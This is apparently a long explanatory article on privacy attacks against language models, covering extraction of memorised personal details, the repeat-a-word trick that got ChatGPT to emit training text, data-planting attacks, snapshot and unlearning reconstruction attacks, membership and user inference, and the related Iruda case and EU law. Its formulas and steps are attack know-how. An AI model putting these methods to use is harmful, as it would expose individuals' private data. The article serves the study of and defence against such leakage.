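Researchers trained a small network on 140 million sentences by 4.4 million Reddit users. It leaked 3,757 sequences, each written by only one user. Of these, 759 were longer than nine tokens, but most of the long ones came from bots that post the same notice repeatedly, in one case more than 34,000 times. A comparison model trained only on news correctly predicted 159 sequences unique to one Reddit user, so a small part of the total can be predicted without training on Reddit.

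To find the worst case, Inan and colleagues compared the model's average loss on each leaked sequence with that of a model that had not trained on it. The largest gap was 17.75. Among sequences that occurred only once, the largest was 4.60, which means that training on the sequence had made each token about 100 times as likely on average. The model had therefore learned at least one person's unrepeated words, but it could not have leaked a rare handle because its vocabulary contained only the 10,000 most common words.

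That limit does not apply to a model that builds words from smaller tokens. When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned a compact version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million longer Reddit posts, it correctly predicted 333,099 sequences unique to one user, compared with 115,920 before fine-tuning. Many of these sequences were fragments the model could copy from earlier in the same post. But the sequences for which fine-tuning made the most difference often contained personal details.

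This check gives the model the true beginning of every post, which few outsiders have. An attacker who is also a user can get around that by planting text of her own. Jayaraman, Ghosh and colleagues tested such an attack in *Active Data Pattern Extraction Attacks on Generative Language Models* (2022), using the kind of model that suggests short replies to a message. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on 100,000 message-reply pairs from Reddit. To stand in for secrets, they inserted phrases such as "password kamikaze" into the replies, putting each copy in a different reply. The attacker added the message "Give me all passwords" with a reply that listed five made-up passwords. After training, she sent 20 variations of this message and read the three suggested replies to each.

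The table gives the average number of secrets recovered out of 100, when the training data contained ten copies of each.

| Secret | After ten passes over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Email name, without the domain | 22 | 3 |
| Password | 37 | 22 |
| Email name with its password | 17 | 1 |

When each secret occurred only once, the attack recovered none, even after ten passes. The passwords came from a public list of common ones, so this result also makes it unlikely that the model guessed them. The model's predictions on new messages stopped improving after two passes, so ten were more than necessary. An attacker who could also compare the model's probabilities with those of the original GPT-2 recovered 31 or 32 secrets of each kind after ten passes, but only one email name in total when each secret occurred once.

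The surrounding text was real and came from social media, but the secrets all followed a fixed label. The name of a hospital in an ordinary post has no such label before it, so the attacker would find it harder to write a prompt that extracts the name.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Nils Lukas and colleagues divided attacks on personal details by what the attacker knows:

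- In extraction, she knows nothing about the text and collects every name or address that the model produces.
- In reconstruction, she has the text with the detail blacked out, such as "Second round of chemo at ___ on Friday", and tries to fill the gap.
- In inference, she also has a list of candidates, such as the city's hospitals, and chooses among them.

GPT-2 can't use the words after a gap to predict what fills it, so *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) uses two steps to reconstruct the missing text. The attacker first generates candidates with the model from the text before the gap. She then inserts each candidate, adds the text after the gap, and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

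Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails and Yelp reviews of health services. For a large model trained on the rulings, extraction found about 23% of the personal details, and about 30% of the details it produced were genuine. Reconstruction, which fills in a missing detail, was correct about 18% of the time. Inference, which chooses the missing detail from a list of 100 candidates, was correct about 70% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A list of candidates therefore makes an attack much more accurate, and someone who knows the person could easily write one. But court rulings repeat the names of those involved, so these rates are probably too high for a name that occurs once in a short post.

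### Chatbots already in use

Companies train chatbots further to answer questions and refuse some requests, so the models rarely just continue a text, which hides much of what they have memorised. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this in ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions, it stopped and wrote unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. For about 200 dollars, they obtained more than 10,000 distinct training passages, some of which contained people's contact details.

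That experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and OpenAI has since restricted such prompts. Newer chatbots can still leak training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the same year in which researchers extracted large parts of copyrighted books, almost word for word, from deployed systems. However, well-known books appear many times in training data, so a chatbot that can reproduce one may not have memorised a post that appeared only once.

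### Training on harmless facts

Later training can also make memorised data easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (August 2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 1,052 factual questions, such as when a celebrity was born. None of the questions or answers contained an email address.

They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer that contained the correct fact scored 1, and any other answer scored 0.1 unless it was empty. Training then depends on how far each answer's score $r_i$ lies from the average of its group:

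$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, it gets a value of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The model becomes more likely to give the right answer and less likely to give the wrong ones. It can only be rewarded for facts that it sometimes produces already, so the training mainly improves its recall.

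Zhang and Mireshghallah then tested whether recall had also improved for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron collection. They left out addresses that follow a common pattern, such as first name and surname, because a model could guess those. In one test, they gave the model a person's name and asked for the address. In the other, they only asked it to list Enron addresses.

| Model | Parameters | Addresses recalled by name, before | After | Real addresses listed, before | After |
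|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 5% | 13.5% | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 15.5% | 37% | 50 | 83 |

A greater willingness to guess cannot alone explain the change, because the models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, and 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were genuine both before and after training. DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused at least as often after training as before, so a developer who checks only refusals and general ability would miss the change.

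The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the point in training where recall was highest, which biases the results towards large increases. The three models also differ in design and training data, so the pattern across them can't be attributed to model size alone. The Enron collection has been public for two decades, and the same addresses appear in the headers of many messages. A handle that appears in only a few posts is memorised much more weakly and so is harder to recover.

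### Asking in another language

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (October 2026) tried to extract Twitter handles, email addresses and phone numbers from language models. They gave each model the 200 tokens that preceded one of these details on an English web page, then repeated the attack with the same passage translated into Italian, French, Spanish and German. They searched online for 200 of the translations of each kind and found none, so the translations were probably not in the models' training data.

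The table gives the share of details that three of the seven models produced exactly. Each was asked for 9,005 handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. GPT-J was trained mostly on English, and the other two on many languages.

| Detail | GPT-J 6B, English | GPT-J 6B, Italian | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Llama 3.2 3B, Italian | Qwen2.5 7B, English | Qwen2.5 7B, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
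| Twitter handle | 11.3% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Email address | 15.5% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| Phone number | 16.5% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 9.5% | 1.9% |

In English, all three models leaked phone numbers more often per attempt than any other detail. Nazare and colleagues write that handles leaked at far higher rates than the other details, which is true of the raw counts, but they tested three times as many handles as phone numbers. Handles stand out in translation, where Llama 3.2 3B produced nine for every ten it had produced in English.

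For the models trained on many languages, changing the wording reduced leakage of handles and email addresses much more than changing the language. For GPT-J, however, translation into Italian alone cut the number of email addresses to about a sixth. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English passages, the models produced about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses, and with paraphrases in another language, about a tenth. An attacker who remembers roughly what a page was about can therefore extract far fewer of these details than one who has a copy. The pages were blogs, forums and news articles, and 200 tokens is more than ten times the length of Mara's post.

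### Models that fill gaps

Diffusion language models, a newer kind of model, can use the words on both sides of a gap. They start with some or all tokens masked and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Researchers disagree about whether these models leak less than ordinary ones, mainly because their studies test different attacks.

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion language model and an ordinary one, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data, followed by one pass over the Enron emails. They then gave each model the 100 tokens that came before each of 3,000 email addresses. They counted an address as extractable if the model had at least an even chance of producing it within 10,000 tries. The ordinary model had 213 extractable addresses and the diffusion model had 16. Diffusion models leaked more when they filled in fewer tokens at each step. For LLaDA-8B, a larger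 diffusion model, the number of extractable addresses rose from 9 when it filled the whole gap at once to 179 when it filled one token at a time.

Wang and Asokan argue that an attacker who has a copy of the training data with the personal details removed would use the text on both sides of each gap, not only the text before it. A diffusion model can take all of this text as input, and giving it the full context recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details as giving it the preceding text alone. LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of email addresses after five passes over 10,000 Enron messages, while Llama 2 7B recovered 35.9% by continuing the text. Llama 2 still did better when the attacker used the text after the gap to rank its suggestions, as in Lukas and colleagues' reconstruction attack.

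A platform that published posts with the names blacked out would create these gaps. However, the passages in the experiments were 100 tokens long, and a short post gives the model far less context.

### What the prompt already gives away

A correct answer is not always a memory. Given the name Tomek Bielski, almost any model could guess that his address begins with "tomek.bielski". In January 2026, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the reported leakage such hints explain. For a detail $s$ and a prompt $p$, they compute

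$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that occurs in both}}{\text{length of } s},$$

after removing differences in formatting. For "tomek.bielski", the overlap with the name is 1. For an address that begins "runner84", it is close to 0, and a model that produced it would need another source.

The researchers tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters on details from web pages in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model produced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for correct addresses and 0.50 for incorrect ones. The success rate was close to zero when the overlap was below 0.5. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers supplied only the person's name or other details about them, most of the correct addresses were at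 Gmail and closely resembled the owner's name.

The study makes a strong case that many earlier success rates are too high. But an overlap doesn't prove that the model inferred an address, because it may have memorised one that it could also have inferred. Luo and colleagues' measure excludes such cases. The distinction also matters less to the person whose address is exposed either way.

The result also doesn't extend to every model. Zhang and Mireshghallah excluded guessable addresses and still recovered 37% of the rest from DeepSeek-V3.1, which has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the cue study. Their prompt asked for a list without giving any names. Together, the two studies suggest that models retain few details from ordinary web pages, but that large models retain details repeated as often as the Enron addresses.

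The same doubt applies to the Twitter handles. Nazare and colleagues suggest that handles leak because pages often repeat them near a username or a mention. If the handle already appears in the 200-token prompt, the model may only be copying it. Translation leaves usernames unchanged, which could explain why handles survived it so well.

### Leakage without an attack

Because most users never try to extract data, in June 2026 Barmina and colleagues compared their attack with four ways of using a model without attacking it: giving it everyday sentences, sentences close in subject to the training data, a single common word, or no prompt at all. The attack had produced matches of at least 50 tokens in 9% to 14% of outputs. Everyday sentences produced such matches in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs, and sentences close in subject to the training data did so in 1.4% to 2.8%.

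A single common word generally led to about as much copying as the attack. With no prompt at all, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%. To compare ordinary use with an attack, the researchers divide the rate without an attack, $f_p$, by the sum of both rates:

$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c},$$

where $f_c$ is the rate under attack. A score of 0.5 means that the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, the score is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, so the attack reproduced much less than the model did by itself.

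Some of this unprompted text appeared only once in the training data, so it was not widely copied boilerplate. For Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long passage of this kind, compared with 5.1% of outputs under attack. Chatbot users normally give a prompt, so the low rates for everyday sentences are more relevant to them. But those rates come from models without chatbot training, which could raise or lower them.

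### The Iruda chatbot

The best-known leak of private messages through a chatbot involved Iruda, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the personality of a 20-year-old student. Without any sophisticated attack, users soon noticed that some of its replies contained what looked like real people's names and addresses. Iruda had also made abusive remarks about minorities, and the company withdrew it in January 2021.

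South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission traced the messages to two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, where people had uploaded private KakaoTalk chats to learn how a partner felt about them. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to develop Iruda, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. The apps' terms mentioned developing new services, but the commission decided that users could not have expected a service like Iruda. In April 2021 it fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000 at the time). It also found that Scatter Lab had put 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, some with first names and places.

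Iruda chose its replies from a stored collection of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. It could therefore repeat a message word for word even if the message occurred only once and the model had retained little of its training data. Although Iruda is often cited as a case of memorisation, it is weak evidence of how often text generators reproduce private chats. It is good evidence of what happens when a company reuses such chats carelessly. The chats also contained messages from the other people in the conversations, who had never used either app.

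### When a model counts as anonymous

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, which would leave the model itself outside data protection law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, disagreed in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It held that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities must assess each model individually.

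A developer who wants a model to count as anonymous has to show that personal data about people in the training set is very unlikely to be extracted directly from the model or obtained, intentionally or not, through queries. The assessment must take account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board expects authorities to look at the developer's choice of data, training methods and tests against known attacks, including membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training text.

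If a company unlawfully trained a model on posts but the finished model is anonymous, the Board considers that the General Data Protection Regulation no longer applies to the model's use. If the model is not anonymous, the unlawful training may affect whether the company can lawfully use it.

The Board set no acceptable rate of extraction, and the experiments show that choosing one would be hard, because the same model may reveal almost nothing in reply to everyday sentences and far more to someone who has the preceding text. Zhang and Mireshghallah's results show that a test can also go out of date. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, so testing only the released version would not cover all the means of extraction that others are likely to use.

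In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names may be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the regulation. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026 that the proposal would narrow the meaning of personal data too far. Under such a rule, a company could more easily argue that a model is anonymous in its own hands. That argument would be weak for memorised text such as a full name with a phone number, which identifies the person to anyone who reads it.

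## What comparing two versions of a model reveals

An attacker with only one version of a model has to pick memorised posts out of everything else it can write. With versions from before and after a developer added posts to the training data, she can look for phrases whose probability changed. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) tests this snapshot attack on models trained on Reddit comments.

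### Scoring a phrase

The attack compares the probabilities that the old model $M$ and the new model $M'$ give to each token of a phrase, and adds up the differences. The sum is the differential score:

$$DS(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\,p_{M'}(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}) - p_M(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\,\big].$$

Suppose a developer updates a model with posts that include one by Mara. The table compares a phrase from her post with a common greeting, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token.

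| Phrase | Old model | New model | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| round of chemo | 0.001, 0.40, 0.002 | 0.011, 0.45, 0.302 | 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.36 |
| good morning everyone | 0.04, 0.59, 0.31 | 0.04, 0.60, 0.30 | 0 + 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 |

The new model alone gives the greeting nearly five times the probability of Mara's phrase, so someone with only that model would see the greeting first, whereas the differential score puts Mara's phrase first. A relative version of the score divides each difference by the old probability, which gives "round of chemo" a score of about 160, almost all of it from "chemo". Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used the relative score on real messages because random differences between training runs affected it less.

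With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{20}$ possible five-word phrases, too many to score. The attacker therefore uses a beam search, as FILM does, but ranks the phrases by differential score. She keeps the best 5,000 two-word phrases, then the best 2,500 three-word phrases, and so on. She doesn't need to know any of the added text, but the search can drop a phrase that begins with a common word, because the update barely changes that word's probability.

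### Planted phrases in Reddit comments

The researchers trained one model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments and another on the same comments plus copies of a five-word canary, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". They did this with both a four-layer transformer and a small recurrent network, an older design suited to phone keyboards. The table gives the canary's differential score, which cannot exceed 5.

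| Words in the canary | Recurrent network, 5 copies | 50 copies | 500 copies | Transformer, 5 copies | 50 copies | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rare | 2.83 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.97 | 3.99 |
| Rare first, common last | 0.42 | 3.66 | 3.98 | 0.25 | 3.66 | 3.97 |
| Mixed | 0.23 | 3.04 | 3.92 | 0.39 | 3.25 | 3.96 |
| Common first, rare last | 0.74 | 1.59 | 2.89 | 0.18 | 1.87 | 3.10 |

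Five copies amount to about one canary token per million. At that rate, the search found the canary made entirely of rare words but missed most of the other types. Comparing two versions still revealed much more than examining one. *The Secret Sharer* had failed to recover the middle word of a five-word canary from a single, similar network, although the canary occurred twice as often and the attacker knew the other four words.

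### Messages from real forums

For a more realistic test, the researchers added messages from newsgroups, early internet discussion forums. Messages from the hockey newsgroup increased the training data by about 1%. Without any prompt, the search returned phrases such as "Minnesota North Stars playoff" and "National Hockey League champions", which reveal the messages' subject.

The phrases are less reliable as quotations. The researchers examined ten phrases from an update with messages about Middle East politics. Only three occurred word for word in the messages, each at least 12 times. The phrase "Arab governments invaded Turkey" occurred in neither the messages nor the Reddit comments.

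Background knowledge made exact recovery easier. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit data. When the attacker compared the two versions and supplied the word "Turkey", the phrase ranked second. With only the new model, it was not among the top 10,000 results, and the attacker would have needed to supply "Turkey searched an" to get it into the top 100. Without a prompt, the two-version search missed the phrase because it had discarded the beginning early on. The full phrase's score was high enough for eighth place.

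The attacker had to know more of a phrase to find it if it was rarer. "Israel allows freedom of religion" occurred three times and ranked 789th when she knew the first two words. A six-word phrase that occurred twice came near the top only when she knew the first five. These results suggest that an attacker looking for a post that appeared once would have to know most of it already. The 10,000-word vocabulary also excludes rare handles, as it did in Inan and colleagues' small network.

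### Retraining, continued training and added public text

A developer can update a model by retraining from scratch on the old and new text together, or by training the old model further on the new text alone. For the mixed canary with 50 copies, retraining gave a differential score of 3.04. The score stayed the same when the researchers also added as many ordinary Reddit comments as the old model had trained on. Continued training gave higher scores, between 3.25 and 3.56.

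Adding public text hid some of the real messages more effectively. After continued training on the newsgroup alone, the phrase "Little resistance was offered" had a relative score of 215. Mixing in Reddit comments equal to 5% of the original data reduced this to 25, and 20% reduced it to 3. With retraining, however, the score stayed between 22 and 26 however much public text was added, so this method does not reliably conceal an update.

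The order of training mattered more. When the researchers trained the model further on the canaries and then on public text only, the mixed canary's score fell to 0.26. An attacker who doesn't have the version saved between those two stages may therefore find little.

### When the update is a deletion

The same comparison can expose deleted text. If Mara asks a developer to delete her posts and the developer retrains without them, only the old version reflects her posts. Anyone who has both versions can subtract the new probabilities from the old ones and search for text that became less likely. The new model may reveal nothing about Mara by itself, but publishing it gives anyone with the old model a way to find her posts. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that withdrawing the old model is hard because some users update late and others may have made copies.

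The problem also affects small models. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a deleted record almost perfectly from two versions of a linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models. Their experiments used tabular and image data.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested the idea on language models retrained without the deleted text. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and chooses each next token by

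$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}),$$

where $w$ is greater than 1, so the formula exaggerates the difference between the versions. With $w = 2$, $q$ is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2 / p_{\text{new}}$. Suppose that after "at St Anne's on" the old model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.35 and "Friday" 0.30, while the new model gives them 0.35 and 0.10. The old model alone would write "Monday". The formula gives "Monday" a weight of 0.35 and "Friday" 0.90, so the attack writes "Friday", which is correct. To avoid nonsense, it ignores tokens that the old model considers extremely unlikely.

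The table shows how often the attack completed deleted sentences from BBC news articles exactly, given the first half of each.

| Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

Comparing the two versions added only about five percentage points to the success rate for Llama 2, where most of the leakage came from the old version, but more than doubled the rate for the smaller Phi-1.5. In a test with invented medical records, where the attacker knew details such as the patient's name and date of birth, it raised the rate from 14% to 21%. Adding unrelated text, ten times as much as the researchers had deleted, reduced recovery only slightly.

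### Unlearning without retraining

Retraining a large model after every deletion request is expensive. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model, for example by training it to have a higher loss on the deleted text. This leaves a more concentrated trace of that text, which the October 2026 attack *TRACE* (2026) uses to reconstruct deleted texts without knowing how any of them begins:

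1. Compare the two versions' embedding tables. As in gradient leakage, the affected rows give a list of the deleted text's tokens. For a model with a shared input and output table, take the 6,000 rows that changed most.
2. Build many different openings from this list with a beam search.
3. Complete the openings, using the same score to rank the candidates:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x) - P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)^{a}}.$$

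Here $P$ is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The score is high when unlearning has made a text much less likely but its perplexity under the old model is still low. The exponent $a$ grows with the length of the text, so the search can keep a candidate with an unusual opening but drops it if the full sentence is still unusual.

On Llama 2 7B, the attack recovered at least 90% of the deleted texts when the developer deleted eight at a time, and 71% to 74% when the developer deleted 128. The texts were either news sentences or questions and answers about invented authors. A text counted as recovered if the output contained all its words in the right order, even with extra words in between. The models were trained on only a few thousand texts, with five passes over each, so they had probably memorised them more strongly than most fine-tuned models memorise their training data.

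In a test with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the attack recovered 51% of the deleted sentences after four passes over the data when it used both versions' weights, and 27.5% when it used only their output probabilities. When the developer instead retrained the model without the sentences, the attack recovered 5%, so retraining protects much better against it, though not completely.

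Unlearning can also leave traces that an attacker can find without the old version. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024), Du, Wang and colleagues identified over 70% of unlearned texts with an error rate below 0.1%. This figure describes a worst case, because they had deliberately given the texts wrong labels, which makes any remaining trace easier to detect. Excessive unlearning is another clue, because it leaves the model with a suspiciously high loss on the unlearned text. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024), unlearning raised from 60% to 90% the share of texts that an attack on GPT-Neo 1.3B identified without false alarms.

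A model's refusals can reveal which subjects it was trained to avoid. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that puts different names into standard questions and looks for the names that produce the strongest refusals. If a developer trained a chatbot to refuse questions about Mara's illness, an attacker could infer from the refusals that there was something to find.

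### How one person's deletion affects others

Deleting some people's data can expose people who remain. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the records most vulnerable to a privacy attack and found that the same attack then succeeded on records that had seemed safe.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in language models. The researchers inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then prompted the model 25,000 times, deleted every address it produced from the training text, and fine-tuned the original model again without them. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. It took four rounds of deletion before the same prompts produced no more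 addresses. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

Some variation between training runs is normal, so the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything, for comparison. The models with deletions revealed more new addresses in every comparison. The first model already had a low loss on the newly exposed addresses, which suggests it had been close to producing them.

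Adding data can have a similar effect. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses in the training data tenfold, the model produced up to about 7.5 times as many of the original ones. New text can also lead the model to produce an address from earlier in training if the text contains similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases, and when they removed the overlapping text and repeated that part of the training, the model produced only 10 of those addresses. Mara's privacy can therefore change with each version of the model, even if her own posts stay the same.

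A person who asks a developer to delete her data may also be an attacker. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to the versions of the model before and after her request helps her infer whose data the developer kept.

### Which conditions hold today

Anyone who downloads an open model can compute its full output probabilities, and its publisher cannot recall the copies. Many fine-tuned models also have a public starting point. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) gives Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. If a developer fine-tunes an open model on forum posts and publishes the result, an attacker can legally download both versions and run a snapshot attack on her own computer.

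In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tested such pairs using models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used the same kind of formula as Wu and colleagues, with the fine-tuned model in place of the old version and the model before fine-tuning in place of the new one. In 16 of 20 cases, they recovered several specific facts from the fine-tuning data using prompts as vague as "The" or no prompt at all.

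However, the training data consisted of synthetic documents written to teach a few false facts, so the same details recurred throughout. In four of the five collections, 25% to 56% of the documents mentioned a fictional Dr Elena Rodriguez, and her name kept appearing in the output. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker could recover a forum's recurring subjects and names, but weak evidence that the attacker could recover a post that appeared once.

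The attacker may not need the exact starting model. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports an attack on a model based on Llama 2 7B that gave almost the same results when Google's Gemma 7B was used for comparison. However, the test used mathematical text, and different models' predictions may be more similar for mathematical text than for slang.

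Hosted chatbots are harder to attack, because the attack by Brzozowski and colleagues does not work if the service hides the model's probabilities or shows only those of the most likely tokens, and because a company can withdraw the old version. But Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker could have saved the old model's probabilities for particular texts while they were available.

Successive generations of a model are also less suitable for comparison than a model and its fine-tuned variant. A new generation often has a different design, a different vocabulary and far more training data, so most changes in probability are unrelated to one person's posts. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues considered only updates to the training data. Their study is the only one of these to use Reddit comments, and nobody has repeated it with a current model and ordinary users' posts.

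## Detecting whether a person's posts were used in training

An outsider may only need to know whether a developer trained on a particular person's writing, without recovering any of it. Membership inference tests whether a single text, such as Mara's chemotherapy post, was in the training data. User inference tests whether any of her writing was used, so a stranger with a few of her public posts could try to find out whether a keyboard company had trained on her private messages. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes both from user-level membership inference, in which the attacker has the texts that a person may have contributed, such as Mara's whole Reddit history, and combines the evidence from all of them.

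Confirming that a person's text was used in training is harmful in itself when it reveals that they appear in a sensitive collection, such as hospital records or posts from an eating disorder forum. For a general model trained on much of the web, it reveals little more than that the person posts online. Kandpal and colleagues point out in a longer 2023 version of their paper that this confirmation can also be a first step towards extracting details about the person.

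The same tests can help Mara if a company won't say whether it used her posts. She is better placed than a stranger because she has all her own posts, including deleted ones if she kept copies. But she needs strong evidence to accuse a company, so false alarms matter as much to her as missed cases.

### Looking at the ranks of rare words

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, designed a test for this kind of audit. Their main target was a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, and the auditor sees only its ranked list of likely next words, without probabilities. The audit has five steps:

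1. Train ten shadow models, which imitate the target, on text by other people. Keep some people's text out of the training.
2. Go through each person's posts and record where the shadow model ranked every word that actually came next.
3. Count how many of the ranks fall into each range, which gives one histogram per person.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell the histograms of contributors from those of everyone else.
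5. Make a histogram of Mara's posts with the target model and give it to the classifier.

Song and Shmatikov found that their model gave common words much the same probabilities in training comments as in new ones, but ranked rare words much higher in the comments it had trained on. For example, a model might rank "of" first after "Second round" whether or not it trained on Mara's post, but rank "chemo" 40th after "Second round of" if it trained on the post and 900th if it did not.

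An ordinary check for overfitting would not show that an audit could identify whose comments the model was trained on. The model predicted 18% of words correctly in its training comments and 21% in new ones, yet the audit identified all contributors without error when the model had trained on comments from 300 people. Rare words hardly affected the model's overall accuracy because the most common fifth of the vocabulary made up 87% of the words in the training comments.

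With up to 1,000 people in the training data, the audit scored at least 95% on every measure. At 4,000 people, the AUROC was still about 90%, but precision, the share of flagged people who had contributed data, fell below 80%. Half of the people in the test were contributors. If only one in 100 were, a precision of 80% would drop to about 4%. The results were worse still at 10,000 people, and Song and Shmatikov expected the method to fail for models trained on data from many tens of thousands.

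The audit's performance also depends on how many words the model shows. The table gives the audit's AUROC on Reddit, with shadow models trained either on Reddit comments or on Wikipedia text divided among artificial "users".

| Words the model shows | Shadow models trained on Reddit | Shadow models trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 59% |
| 50 | 65% | 66% |
| 100 | 79% | 71% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

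An auditor does not need data like the target's, but a phone keyboard that suggests only three words gives her almost no information about whether a person's posts were used in training.

Detection requires only a few posts if they are well chosen. A single post with unusually rare words gave an AUROC between 80% and 90%, depending on the task, and eight such posts gave nearly perfect results. Fewer than eight randomly chosen posts worked poorly.

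To test whether the audit depends on exact wording, Song and Shmatikov translated the comments into Japanese and back before running it. With Google's translations, the scores still separated contributors from non-contributors fairly well (an AUROC of 86%), but the classifier flagged only 17% of contributors because its threshold, learned from clean text, was too strict for garbled text. An auditor would not notice this problem, since she would not know who had contributed.

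The audit did no better than guessing against a model trained on data from 5,000 people with user-level differential privacy, at an epsilon of about 4.1. However, that model predicted only 15% of words correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on data from 100 people, and it almost never suggested a rare word.

### Recognising a person from other posts

Training ten shadow models is cheap for a small network and far too expensive for a large language model. Kandpal and colleagues replaced them with one reference model, usually the version from before fine-tuning. The attacker takes $m$ texts by the same person and computes

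$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model. Dividing by the reference removes much of the effect of easy wording, which both models predict well. The table works this out for three of Mara's posts that the developer did not use, with invented numbers.

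| Post | $\ln p_\theta$ | $\ln p_{\text{ref}}$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About her hospital | −42.0 | −43.5 | 1.5 |
| About the weather | −30.0 | −29.6 | −0.4 |
| About her running club | −55.2 | −56.2 | 1.0 |

The average is 2.1/3, or 0.7. If the attacker's threshold is 0.5, she concludes that Mara contributed, even though the weather post alone would suggest that Mara did not. To set a sensible threshold, the attacker needs scores for similar people who did not contribute.

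The attack can work on posts that weren't used in training because people repeat themselves. If the model has learned from Mara's other posts that she writes "chemo brain" and never uses capitals, its loss on her next post will be lower. In the experiments, fine-tuning kept lowering the loss on new texts by contributors while the loss on texts by other people rose. The attack's success grew almost exactly in step with the gap between the two losses.

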